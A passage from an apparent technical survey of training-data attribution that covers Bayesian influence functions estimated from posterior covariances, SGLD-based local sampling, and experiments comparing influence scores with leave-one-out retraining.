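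Both groups chose $h_0$ partly by checking how well the resulting estimates predicted performance on unseen data, so the scale of the scores is partly fitted. Nickl and colleagues tried four values from 0.01 to 0.5, and Shen and colleagues tried three from 0.008 to 0.05 for the ImageNet scores. A value that gives well-scaled removal scores may also produce a less accurate network. When Shen and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 images with different values of $h_0$, accuracy was 92.7% at 0.5, 86.7% at 0.01, and 9.9% at 0.001, which is no better than guessing.

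## Can sampling nearby weights replace the curvature calculation?

Nickl and colleagues needed a Gaussian approximation, and therefore an estimate of the curvature, to divide an example's contribution out of a network's posterior. We can instead draw many sets of weights from the posterior and record each example's loss at each set. The covariance between two examples' losses estimates how removing one would affect the loss on the other, without a Hessian or individual examples' gradients. This works well for ordinary Bayesian models, but for deep networks it replaces the curvature calculation with a sampling problem that has its own difficulties.

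### The covariance identity

Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test example. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$, where the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ contains each $\ell_i$ multiplied by its example weight $w_i$. The posterior average of $\phi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi] = \frac{\int \phi(\theta)\,e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}\,d\theta}{\int e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}\,d\theta}$$

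Differentiating either integral with respect to $w_i$ brings down a factor of $-\ell_i$, so the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial w_i} = -\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\ell_i] + \mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i] = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ell_i)$$

This derivative, the Bayesian influence function (BIF), measures how the average of $\phi$ responds to raising an example's weight. Removing the example lowers its weight, so the estimated removal effect is the covariance with a plus sign. Removal makes network weights with a high loss on that example more probable, so the average of $\phi$ rises if $\phi$ is also high at those weights.

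For the coin with seven heads and three tails, the covariance has the same sign as the exact change. Under the posterior, the covariance between the probability of heads and the loss on a head is −0.028, and removing a head changes its posterior mean by −0.030. For a tail, the covariance is 0.056 and the exact change is 0.061.

The derivation requires only that the integrals exist and that we may differentiate inside them. The loss doesn't need a unique minimum or a second derivative.

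### A check on a quadratic loss

In the model with labels 1, 2, 3 and 10, the posterior over the single weight is a Gaussian with mean 4 and variance 1/4. Write $\Delta$ for the deviation of a sampled weight from 4. The loss on example $i$ is then $e_i^2/2 + e_i\Delta + \Delta^2/2$, and the covariances are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,\ell_i) = \frac{e_i}{4}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\ell_j,\ell_i) = \frac{e_i e_j}{4} + \frac{1}{32}$$

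The influence function gives the same expressions without the 1/32. With $N$ labels, the two terms in the loss covariance become $e_ie_j/N$ and $1/(2N^2)$, so the influence function is the leading term when $N$ is large.

| Effect of removing the label 10 | Influence function | Covariance | Exact, posterior average | Exact, retrained weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the weight | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −2 |
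| On the loss for the 10 | 9 | 9.03 | 14.04 | 14 |
| On the loss for the 2 | −3 | −2.97 | −1.96 | −2 |

The additional 1/32 comes from the width of the posterior. Removing an example widens the posterior, which raises the average loss on every example, even one the model fits perfectly. A single retrained network has no posterior width, so this part of the covariance is not part of its leave-one-out effect.

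Like the influence function, the covariance is only a first-order estimate. Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, gives the next term of the expansion, which we can compute from the same samples. For one removal it is half the average of $(\phi-\mathbb{E}[\phi])(\ell_i-\mathbb{E}[\ell_i])^2$. In the four-label model it adds −0.375 to the estimated change in the weight, which brings the total to −1.875, much closer to −2. The leverage of each label is $v = 1/4$, and the added term supplies the $v$ in $1/(1-v) = 1 + v + v^2 + \dots$

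Covariances are also symmetric, so the estimated effect of example $i$ on the loss for $j$ always equals the estimated effect of $j$ on the loss for $i$. The true effects can differ. For example, removing the 10 changes the loss on the 2 by −2, while removing the 2 changes the loss on the 10 by −3.8.

### From Bayesian sensitivity analysis

Statisticians derived the identity to find out how far a Bayesian conclusion depends on the prior, the model or particular observations. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, prove it for any smooth change to the model and credit earlier versions from as early as 1986. They mainly use it in reverse, to correct some fast approximations to a posterior that get the means right but the variances wrong. They compute how the means respond to small changes in the model, then use those responses to estimate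 the covariances more accurately.

Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, use the covariances to estimate how much a posterior average would vary if someone collected the data again. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws new datasets from the old one and refits the model to each. Their method, the Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife, needs only one set of posterior samples. When the prior has little effect, the estimated variance is the sum of the squared covariances:

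$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ell_i)^2$$

For the weight in the four-label model, the jackknife variance is $(9+4+1+36)/16 = 3.1$, while the posterior variance is 0.25. The posterior assumes label noise with variance 1, which is implausible given the label 10, but the jackknife does not require that assumption.

Giordano and Broderick prove that the estimate converges to the right variance as the data grow, if the number of weights stays fixed and the loss has a single minimum with positive curvature. Deep networks meet neither condition. If the number of weights grows with the data and many of them remain uncertain, the estimate is in general inconsistent, so more data does not remove its error. They conjecture that the error is small when the remaining uncertainty is small.

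For models with few parameters, the covariances closely match the effects of actual removals. In *PosCoSeA*, Ohkubo and Iba (2026) introduce a software package that needs only the posterior samples and each observation's log-likelihood at each sample. They simulated data with 50, 100 or 200 observations, fitted a logistic regression that ignored some of the variation in the data, and refitted it without each observation in turn. The average Spearman correlation between estimated and actual changes was about 0.98 at every size. Agreement was weaker for a model that infers animal numbers from incomplete counts, perhaps partly because its samples were noisier.

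They also applied this second model to counts of tits at 263 sites in Switzerland. One fit took about 1.2 hours, so refitting once for each omitted site would take 13 days. By the covariance estimate, removing a single site would change the national total by less than 1% for about 80% of the sites, and by 4% to 6% for each of the five most influential sites.

### Sampling near the trained weights

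Nobody can sample the full posterior of a large network, and we usually want to know about one trained network anyway. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, therefore sample only near the trained weights $\theta_*$, from the distribution

$$p(\theta) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\beta\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ell_k(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta_*\|^2\Big)$$

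The last term is a Gaussian pull toward $\theta_*$, and the covariances under this distribution give the local BIF. The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Compute and store the loss on every training example and every test example of interest.
3. Draw a random batch $\mathcal{B}$ of $m$ training examples and update the weights:

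$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[\frac{N\beta}{m}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{B}}\nabla\ell_k(\theta) + \gamma(\theta-\theta_*)\Big] + \text{noise of variance } \eta$$

4. Repeat the second and third steps, usually in several independent chains.
5. Compute the covariance between each training example's stored losses and each test example's.

Two of the settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, determine the distribution. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the samples avoid high losses, and the localisation strength $\gamma$ controls how strongly they stay near $\theta_*$. For a single weight with curvature $h$, the samples have variance $1/(\beta h + \gamma)$. To leading order, the covariance between two losses is then

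$$\frac{g_i g_j}{\beta h + \gamma} = \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{g_i g_j}{h + \gamma/\beta}$$

This is the influence function with damping $\gamma/\beta$, apart from the factor $1/\beta$. That factor doesn't affect rankings, but we must multiply the covariance by $\beta$ to estimate the size of a removal effect. In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 0.001, setting $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$ reproduces the damped scores to leading order.

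The step size $\eta$ should affect only how well the chain samples the distribution. With exact gradients and $s = \beta h + \gamma$, the variance settles at $1/[s(1-\eta s/4)]$ instead of $1/s$. This variance is 11% too large when $\eta s = 0.4$, and the chain diverges if $\eta s$ reaches 4. If the step size is very small, the weights hardly move during a short chain, which acts like a stronger pull, much as stopping LiSSA early acts like extra damping.

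### When the Hessian has no inverse

Suppose we train the earlier network, which outputs the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$, on the label 1. Every pair with $ab = 1$ has zero loss. At $a = b = 1$ the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so the influence function is undefined. The covariance needs only averages over a proper probability distribution, which the pull guarantees here. Without the pull, the probability would spread along the whole curve $ab = 1$ and would not have a finite total.

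Damping also makes the Hessian invertible, so the local BIF's advantage over the damped influence function is that it uses the actual shape of the loss. The quadratic approximation treats the valley as a straight line through (1, 1), so it predicts zero loss at (1.5, 0.5), even though the product of the weights there is 0.75 rather than 1. Samples follow the curved valley, which passes through (1.5, 0.67). The difference matters only if the samples spread far enough for the valley to bend noticeably.

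Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, use the same covariances to measure how similarly a network treats two inputs. They argue that many weight settings produce the same outputs, so the properties of any one setting may be accidental. If two tasks use entirely separate weights, the covariance between their losses should be zero. In a small transformer trained on addition and division modulo 97, covariances between the tasks were close to zero, and those within each task were much larger. This supports the method as a measure of shared mechanisms, but the experiment did not remove any examples.

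### Time and memory

The local BIF has no preparation phase, but every draw requires a forward pass over all the examples we want to compare. For $N$ training examples, $Q$ test examples and $p$ weights, the costs compare as follows:

| | Local BIF | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None | A pass over data, then matrix decompositions whose cost grows with the cube of the layer width |
| Computing scores | Draws × $(N+Q)$ × $p$ | $N$ × $Q$ × $p$, if gradients are recomputed |
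| Extra memory | Draws × $(N+Q)$ losses, or $(N+Q)^2$ running covariances | Two square matrices per layer |
| Layers covered | Any differentiable layer | Linear and convolutional layers |

Kreer and colleagues timed the local BIF and EK-FAC on Pythia language models, using 400 training texts, 18 queries and 2,000 draws. For the largest models, the local BIF was about a hundred times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. EK-FAC spent most of its time fitting its matrices to a million texts, and for the model with 2.8 billion weights the matrices took up 41 gigabytes on disk. The matrices can be reused, so EK-FAC's disadvantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. On ResNet-9, an image network with two million weights, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the local BIF.

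Scoring a whole training set with the local BIF takes a lot of computation. The ResNet-9 experiments used 400 draws. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so 400 passes over all 47,500 training images would equal roughly 130 epochs of training, compared with the eight used to train the network.

Sampling noise also limits what the method can detect. With 400 independent draws, an estimated correlation between two losses has a standard error of about 0.05, and successive draws from one chain are not independent. Large self-effects stand out from this noise, but most cross-effects are small and may not. One advantage for language models is that the same draws give the covariance between every training token and every query token.

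### Two settings without agreed values

The main objection to the local BIF is that the quantity it estimates depends on $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Taking more draws improves the estimate of the covariance for the chosen settings, but it cannot show which settings match retraining. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a rigorous way to choose these settings, and their values vary widely between experiments. The last column gives the equivalent damping for an averaged training loss.

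| Experiment | $N\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma/(N\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1, ImageNet photographs | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights, text | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| Pythia, timing tests | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| ResNet-9, retraining | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Pythia, 14 million weights, retraining | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 |

Koh and Liang used a damping of 0.01 on the same scale. The leading term of the local BIF is close to a plain dot product of gradients in any direction where the curvature is far below the damping.

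Kreer and colleagues reply with an ablation on ResNet-9. They varied $N\beta$ from 100 to 3,000 and $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 100,000, and compared the scores with retraining on random subsets. After they discarded the first 100 draws, the rank correlations were stable as long as the recorded losses had leveled off. This is good evidence that rankings for this network do not depend on a lucky choice of $N\beta$ and $\gamma$. However, it does not show that the size of an estimated effect is reliable, because in flat directions a hundredfold change in $\gamma$ changes the covariance by the same factor.

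The rankings were unstable for the small Pythia model, and even the best settings from a wide search did worse than EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to immature sampling methods and expect better samplers to close the gap. They also suggest using $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to control the scale at which we examine the loss.

One of their examples shows a problem with applying this suggestion to leave-one-out estimates. For a photograph of a lemon, the local BIF implied that removing certain pictures of oranges would raise the loss, while EK-FAC implied that removing them would lower it. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right, because oranges could help the network recognise fruit in general but make it worse at telling lemons from oranges. For a fixed retraining procedure, though, the effect of removing a picture has only one sign, so at most one of the two estimates can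 have the sign right.

### Scoring lost information instead

A posterior can also tell us how much an example reduces uncertainty. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a training example by the increase in the entropy of a test output when they withhold the example. They treat the network as linear around its trained weights, which gives the output a Gaussian distribution, and the entropy then depends only on the variance. With $v_*$ for the variance of the test output, $v_i$ for that of the training output, $v_{i*}$ for their covariance and $\sigma^2$ for the assumed label noise, the score is

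$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{v_*^{\setminus i}}{v_*} = \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{v_{i*}^2}{v_*(\sigma^2 - v_i)}\right)$$

The prediction error does not appear in the formula. In the four-label model, removing any label raises the variance of the weight from 1/4 to 1/3, so all four examples score 0.14, but their leave-one-out effects on the weight are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and −2. The score has no sign and doesn't depend on the label, so we can't use it to tell whether an example helps or harms a prediction. Tailor and colleagues designed it this way to credit examples for resolving uncertainty, not for having unusual labels.

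In one test, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images were given a small pattern and a wrong label, which taught the network to misclassify any image with the pattern. For each test image with the pattern, the goal was to find the 50 altered training images from the same original class. The information-loss method ranked all of them in its top 50, while EK-FAC found about 6%. EK-FAC may have missed most of them because the network had fitted the altered images well, which leaves small errors and therefore small influence scores. But comparing the network's internal features found 98.5%, so the test may mostly reward finding similar images.

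In another test, Tailor and colleagues removed the highest-scoring images of the same class as a test image, retrained the network, and checked whether it misclassified the test image. On two image sets, their methods caused more misclassifications than influence-based methods, although on CIFAR-10 the lead over TRAK, which uses compressed gradients, was small. They removed between 50 and 1,200 images at a time, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of removing one.

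## How closely do the scores match retraining, and why do they miss?

The direct way to check a removal score is to delete the example, retrain the network and compare the result with the score. Studies that did this for influence functions used networks that are small by current standards, and they reached different conclusions. Koh and Liang (2017) found a close match in a small image network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the scores often match retraining poorly in larger networks. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, suspected that the poor matches came from flaws in the tests.

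The table lists their main experiments and one by Nickl and colleagues. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs, and Iris contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers. For all the neural networks in the table, retraining started from the trained weights (a warm start).

| Test | Model and data | Examples removed, one at a time | Retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
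| Koh and Liang | Logistic regression, MNIST | 500 with the largest estimated effects | To the new minimum | Close match |
| Koh and Liang | Convolutional network with 2,616 weights, a tenth of MNIST | 100 with the largest estimated effects | 30,000 steps | Pearson 0.86 |
| Basu and colleagues | One hidden layer of 5 units, Iris | The top sixth of the training set | 7,500 steps | Spearman 0.97 with weight decay, 0.51 without |
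| Basu and colleagues | Six image networks, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 40 with the largest estimated effects | 6% of the original steps | Spearman 0.09 to 0.87 |
| Basu and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 with the largest estimated effects | 2 epochs | Both correlations below 0.15 |
| Epifano and colleagues | Networks of various sizes, Iris | 40 with the largest training loss | Last layer only, 7,500 epochs | No significant effect of width or depth |
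| Nickl and colleagues | Three image networks, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 1,000, 1,000 and 100 at random | 200 or 300 epochs | Estimated self-effects roughly in the right order |

### From a small network to ImageNet

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 is impressive because their network had not finished training and its Hessian was not positive definite. But two features of the test made a high correlation easier to get. All 100 measurements concern the same test image, so if extra training changes the loss on that image by the same amount after every removal, the correlation stays the same. Koh and Liang also removed only the images with the largest estimated effects, which spreads the points out along the line. The test therefore could not have detected influential images that the method had scored low.

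Basu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a similar network, and also removed 100 images with scores around the 30th percentile. The correlations were high for the top 100 images and much lower for this second group. Even for the top 100, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

Basu and colleagues could compute the exact Hessian on Iris because the networks were small. Without weight decay (the penalty on squared weights), the Hessian had no inverse and needed damping, and the estimated changes in the weights were much further from the measured ones. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue grew with depth. Basu and colleagues think this partly explains the lower correlation in deeper networks, since a first-order estimate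 is less accurate where the loss curves sharply. Using an approximate inverse made little difference.

For the larger networks, the test images were the one with the highest loss and one with a median loss. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
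|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

With 40 removals, two unrelated lists of numbers have a correlation beyond ±0.31 about one time in twenty. Most of the MNIST correlations for the deeper networks are therefore hard to distinguish from zero. Weight decay improved the match with retraining on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the match was better without it for three of the five networks.

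The ImageNet result is the weakest, but its low correlations may reflect noisy measurements as well as bad scores. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more epochs on all 1.2 million images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68 and the loss on the other rose by 0.07. Removing one image out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss that much. They also report that the measured effects varied a lot, and they doubt that retraining can reliably measure the effect of a single image at this scale.

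### Were the tests at fault?

Epifano and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. The correlation varied between runs, but neither width nor depth had a statistically significant effect on it. They attribute the earlier finding to a lack of repetition.

However, they had also restricted the experiment to the last layer, computing the scores for that layer only and retraining only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer of a standard classifier is a logistic regression on fixed features, and influence functions should work for it however deep the network is. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out an effect of depth when the whole network can change.

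The two groups agree on larger networks. Epifano and colleagues tested a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten repeats each. Only the small network on MNIST had a significant correlation.

They also criticise the Spearman correlation. It was about 0.85 in two of their experiments, although the estimates tracked the measured effects in one and deviated widely from them in the other. This is a good reason to plot the values as well. But the correlation makes poor estimates look good because it ignores the size of the effects, so this flaw can't explain why other correlations were close to zero.

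Their criticism of warm starts is more serious. During retraining, the loss on the test example settled smoothly for the Iris network but jumped sharply for the MNIST network, which suggests that the MNIST network had left its original minimum. They conclude that, because the tests are flawed, there is no evidence against the accuracy of influence functions, but by the same argument the tests provide no evidence for it either.

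The most encouraging results are for self-effects. Nickl and colleagues removed random examples from the training sets of three networks with 62,000 to 895,000 weights. They compared the estimated and measured changes in the predicted probabilities for each removed example. They describe the correlation as good and show it in scatter plots. Most examples had almost no effect, and a small fraction had large ones. Choosing examples at random is a stricter test than choosing those with the highest scores, because it also includes examples with low scores.

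Other features made the test easier. Retraining started at the low learning rate used at the end of the original training, so factors other than the removal probably changed the networks little. The low rate may also have kept some removals from having their full effect. Nickl and colleagues added up the absolute changes over all classes, so the test couldn't detect errors of sign. The test also left out cross-effects, which Koh and Liang measured, as did Basu and colleagues.

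### Five reasons for a mismatch

To find out why the match was poor, Bae and colleagues started with retraining from scratch and changed the procedure one step at a time until it became the influence function. After each step, they measured how far the network's outputs on the training data had moved. The table gives the average distance for three of their networks.

| Source of mismatch | Change to the procedure | Fully connected network, Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-20, MNIST | Small transformer, text |
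|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Start from the trained weights | 2.97 | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | Add a penalty for moving away from the trained weights | 0.39 | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | Replace the training loss by one that the trained weights already minimise | 0.41 | 4.94 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation error | Treat the outputs as linear in the weights and the loss as quadratic | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
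| Solver error | Compute the answer approximately, with LiSSA | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

The warm-start gap exists because a network can fit the same data in many ways. Suppose a model has weights $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0. Example A has output $a$ and label 1, and example B has output $a + b$ and label 2. Training on both gives $a = b = 1$. If we retrain from scratch without B, $b$ stays at 0 and the output for B is 1 instead of 2, so the cold-start effect of removing B is −1. If we remove B but start from the trained weights, the model already fits A perfectly, so the weights don't change and the warm-start effect is 0.

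The proximity gap comes from damping, and the non-convergence gap comes from the extra training that an unfinished network receives. The linearisation error comes from using a first-order estimate, and the solver error comes from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately.

In all the neural networks Bae and colleagues tested, the three gaps together were much larger than the two errors. In logistic regression, all five were negligible. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one researchers usually want.

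A large shift in the outputs lowers the correlation only if the shift differs between removals. The linearisation error is small partly because a single removal barely moves the damped solution, but it rose sharply when a tenth or more of the data was removed. Weight decay reduced all five sources of mismatch. More damping reduced the two errors but widened the proximity gap. Unlike Basu and colleagues, the study found no strong relationship with depth.

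### The proximal Bregman response function

The question that influence functions do answer, according to Bae and colleagues, is the one defined by the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta_s$ be the trained weights, whether or not training has finished. The PBRF gives the weights

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \sum_{k=1}^{N} D_k\big(f_k(\theta), f_k(\theta_s)\big) - \ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2$$

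Bae and colleagues average the first term over the examples. With a sum, $\lambda$ has to be $N$ times as large to have the same effect.

The first term keeps the predictions close to those of the trained network. If we write the loss on example $k$ as a function $\ell_k(u)$ of the output $u$, and $u_s$ for the trained network's output, the Bregman divergence is

$$D_k(u, u_s) = \ell_k(u) - \ell_k(u_s) - \nabla\ell_k(u_s)^\top(u - u_s)$$

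The divergence is the loss minus its tangent at the old output. If the loss is convex in the outputs, the divergence is never negative and is zero at the old output, so the trained weights minimise the first term even if training stopped early. For squared error, the divergence is half the squared change in the output, whatever the label. For cross-entropy, minimising it is equivalent to training on the trained network's predicted probabilities instead of the labels.

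The second term, $-\ell_i$, rewards a higher loss on the deleted example. The last term is the damping penalty.

In the model with labels 1, 2, 3 and 10, the undamped PBRF starting from the trained weight of 4 minimises $2(\theta - 4)^2 - \tfrac12(\theta - 10)^2$. The minimum is at 2, which is the exact leave-one-out answer. Now suppose training had stopped early, at a weight of 3:

| Calculation, starting from 3 | Final weight | Change |
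|---|---|---|
| Continue training with all four labels | 4 | +1 |
| Continue training without the 10 | 2 | −1 |
| Difference between the two runs | | −2 |
| PBRF without damping | 0.67 | −2.33 |
| Influence function | 1.25 | −1.75 |

The simple warm-start comparison gives −1 because the extra training hides half the effect of the removal. The PBRF and the influence function are much closer to the difference between the two runs.

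### Agreement with the PBRF and with retraining

For five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared the influence function's predictions of test loss against the results from cold-start retraining, warm-start retraining and the PBRF. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman correlation.

| Compared with | Fully connected (MLP) | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
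|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | −0.55, 0.01 | −0.19, 0.12 | −0.16, −0.08 | 0.45, −0.07 | 0.09, −0.06 |
| Warm start | 0.22, 0.35 | 0.32, 0.25 | 0.51, 0.58 | −0.28, −0.51 | 0.02, 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.93, 0.52 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.77 | 0.81, 0.76 |

Each correlation comes from only 20 removals. If we treat these as 20 independent points, a Pearson correlation of 0.22 is compatible with anything from about −0.25 to 0.60, while 0.98 is compatible with 0.95 to 0.99. The difference between the retraining and PBRF correlations is therefore reliable, but the differences between networks under retraining are not. The appendix also gives −0.10 instead of −0.55 for what seems to be the same fully connected network, so the negative value deserves little weight.

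Bae and colleagues found a warm-start correlation of 0.32 for LeNet, much lower than the 0.83 that Basu and colleagues found for the top 40 images. It helps explain the difference that Bae and colleagues removed random examples, most of which probably have tiny effects on any test image. Basu and colleagues also found that cold and warm starts gave similar weights and similar correlations. Bae and colleagues instead found a large gap between them, and argue that earlier tests had reduced it through strong regularisation or unusually long training.

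An experiment in the appendix of Bae and colleagues' paper may be more useful in practice than the PBRF. They continued training twice from the same weights, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference, which removes the effect of the extra training. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST, from 0.05 to 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST, and from 0.24 to 0.52 and 0.44 to 0.92 on two small regression datasets.

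Subtracting the same number from every measurement can't change a correlation, so the extra training must have shifted the measurements by different amounts, as it would if they came from different test images. Much of the apparent failure under warm starts came from not controlling for this extra training. The controlled comparison is also a real removal experiment, with no penalty or artificial labels.

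### Predictions that fade as training continues

A control run doesn't make the predictions hold indefinitely. Schioppa and colleagues examined five assumptions behind influence methods:

- **Convexity.** The usual derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum. They prove that this isn't necessary. If the Hessian at a stationary point has an inverse, a small change in an example's weight moves the stationary point slightly, and the influence function gives the direction and rate.
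- **A well-behaved Hessian.** In their ResNet the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the regulariser was only about 0.0001. Using only the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues avoids division by numbers close to zero.
- **No dependence on the path.** A nearby stationary point may exist, but retraining need not reach it.
- **Additive steps.** TracIn adds up the contributions of individual training steps, as if a change at one step had no effect on later steps.
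- **Small differences.** The networks trained with and without the change must stay close enough for a first-order estimate.

They consider the first four repairable. To deal with the path, they follow the difference $\delta_t$ between the two runs step by step. For gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, removing example $i$ gives, to first order,

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta H_t\delta_t + \eta g_{i,t}$$

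where $H_t$ is the Hessian and $g_{i,t}$ the removed example's gradient at step $t$. If a model has one weight, a constant positive curvature $h$ and a constant gradient $g$, the difference settles at $g/h$ as long as the learning rate is not too high. This is the influence function.

TracIn leaves out the middle term, so its estimate keeps growing. If we start the four-label model at its trained weight of 4 and take 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, TracIn predicts a change of −60, but the true change is −2.

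The assumption of small differences fails where the loss curves downwards. With a curvature of −0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies a difference by 1.01, so it grows by a factor of 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000 steps. Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper bound on the difference that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. They also observed exponential growth when they increased the weight of 16 training examples for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for BERT, a language model they trained to classify sentences.

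To test how this affects predictions, they chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples, lowered the weight of one training example at a time, and continued training from a saved copy of the network. A control run used the same batches with the original weights. For BERT, the correlation between predicted and measured changes in loss was high after a few steps, then quickly fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it peaked at only about 0.3 and declined more slowly. For a vision transformer, it reached a high peak and also declined. Because every measurement had a control, the problem that Bae and colleagues identified can't explain this decline.

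However, Schioppa and colleagues made a much stronger change than a removal. They subtracted a hundredth of the example's loss from the loss of every batch. If the batch loss is an average, as is usual, removing one of 50,000 images corresponds to subtracting 0.00002 of its loss, 500 times less. Predictions for an actual removal might stay accurate for longer.

They also found a purely numerical failure. With conjugate gradients as the solver, the correlations were always around zero. This method assumes that all of the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive, but here they were not. Conjugate residuals, a related method without this assumption, restored the predictive power. Some reports of failure may therefore be due to the solver, even though Bae and colleagues, who used the Gauss-Newton matrix, found that the solver error was small.

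### Unreliable, or answers to a different question?

These results show that the scores are unreliable for predicting what the network would have been like if it had never seen an example. Redefining the target as the PBRF doesn't change that. The influence function is by construction a linear approximation to the PBRF, so a correlation of 0.98 between them shows that the approximation is accurate but doesn't show that the PBRF is worth knowing.

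In a comment on the forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, a reader objects that learning an example and later raising its loss is very different from never having learned it. The model with weights $a$ and $b$ is an example. It fits B perfectly, so the PBRF predicts that removing B has no effect, but training from scratch without B changes the output for B from 2 to 1.

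The other reading is still useful because it gives researchers an exact target for checking their algorithms and explains why scores that don't match retraining can still be informative. The controlled warm-start experiment suggests an interpretation between the two, in which influence functions often predict, at least for a while, how continued training with an example differs from continued training without it. That is a real effect of the data, although narrower than the effect of leaving the example out and retraining from scratch.

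Under this reinterpretation, self-effects can still help find wrong labels, because that needs only a useful ranking. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of their MNIST training images and ranked all the images by self-effect. Checking the top 20% found more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions and the PBRF did about equally well. The only baseline was checking images at random. Koh and Liang found that self-effects did better than a stronger baseline, ranking by training loss, but their model was a logistic regression.

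The scores can also help correct wrong predictions with a little more training. Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, changed their labels and trained for at most 50 more steps. For BERT, this fixed many more errors than relabelling random examples did, but for the ResNet the success rate was only about 2% higher. In a smaller test on online comments, they used 14 pairs, each with a misclassified comment and an influential training comment that had the wrong label. When they corrected the matching training comment, the prediction was fixed in three steps on average, compared with about five when the pairs were shuffled.

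The scores can also suggest hypotheses, which then need testing. In the forum post's example, influence scores suggested that a language model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A", and a separate experiment confirmed this.

The scores alone do not support claims about what would have happened without an example. A company that pays data owners for the difference their data made, or says that a particular image caused an error, needs evidence from retraining or from a method validated against retraining. The same applies to claims that a network has "forgotten" an example, if "forgotten" means that the network behaves as though it had never been trained on that example.

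### What later work changed

Most of these experiments retrained a network only once per removal, so they couldn't separate a bad prediction from a noisy measurement. Later, Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the random seed, and the *LoRIF* experiment averaged over 50 seeds. An average over seeds is more stable than the result of a single retraining, which was the measurement behind the dispute over fragility.

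Numerical errors also matter more in later tests than they did for Bae and colleagues. Experiments by Hong and colleagues and tests of ASTRA showed that a more accurate curvature matrix or inverse usually improves the predictions. An error too small to detect amid the noise of a single retraining can matter once researchers average over many retrainings.

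## What should a score predict when training itself is random?

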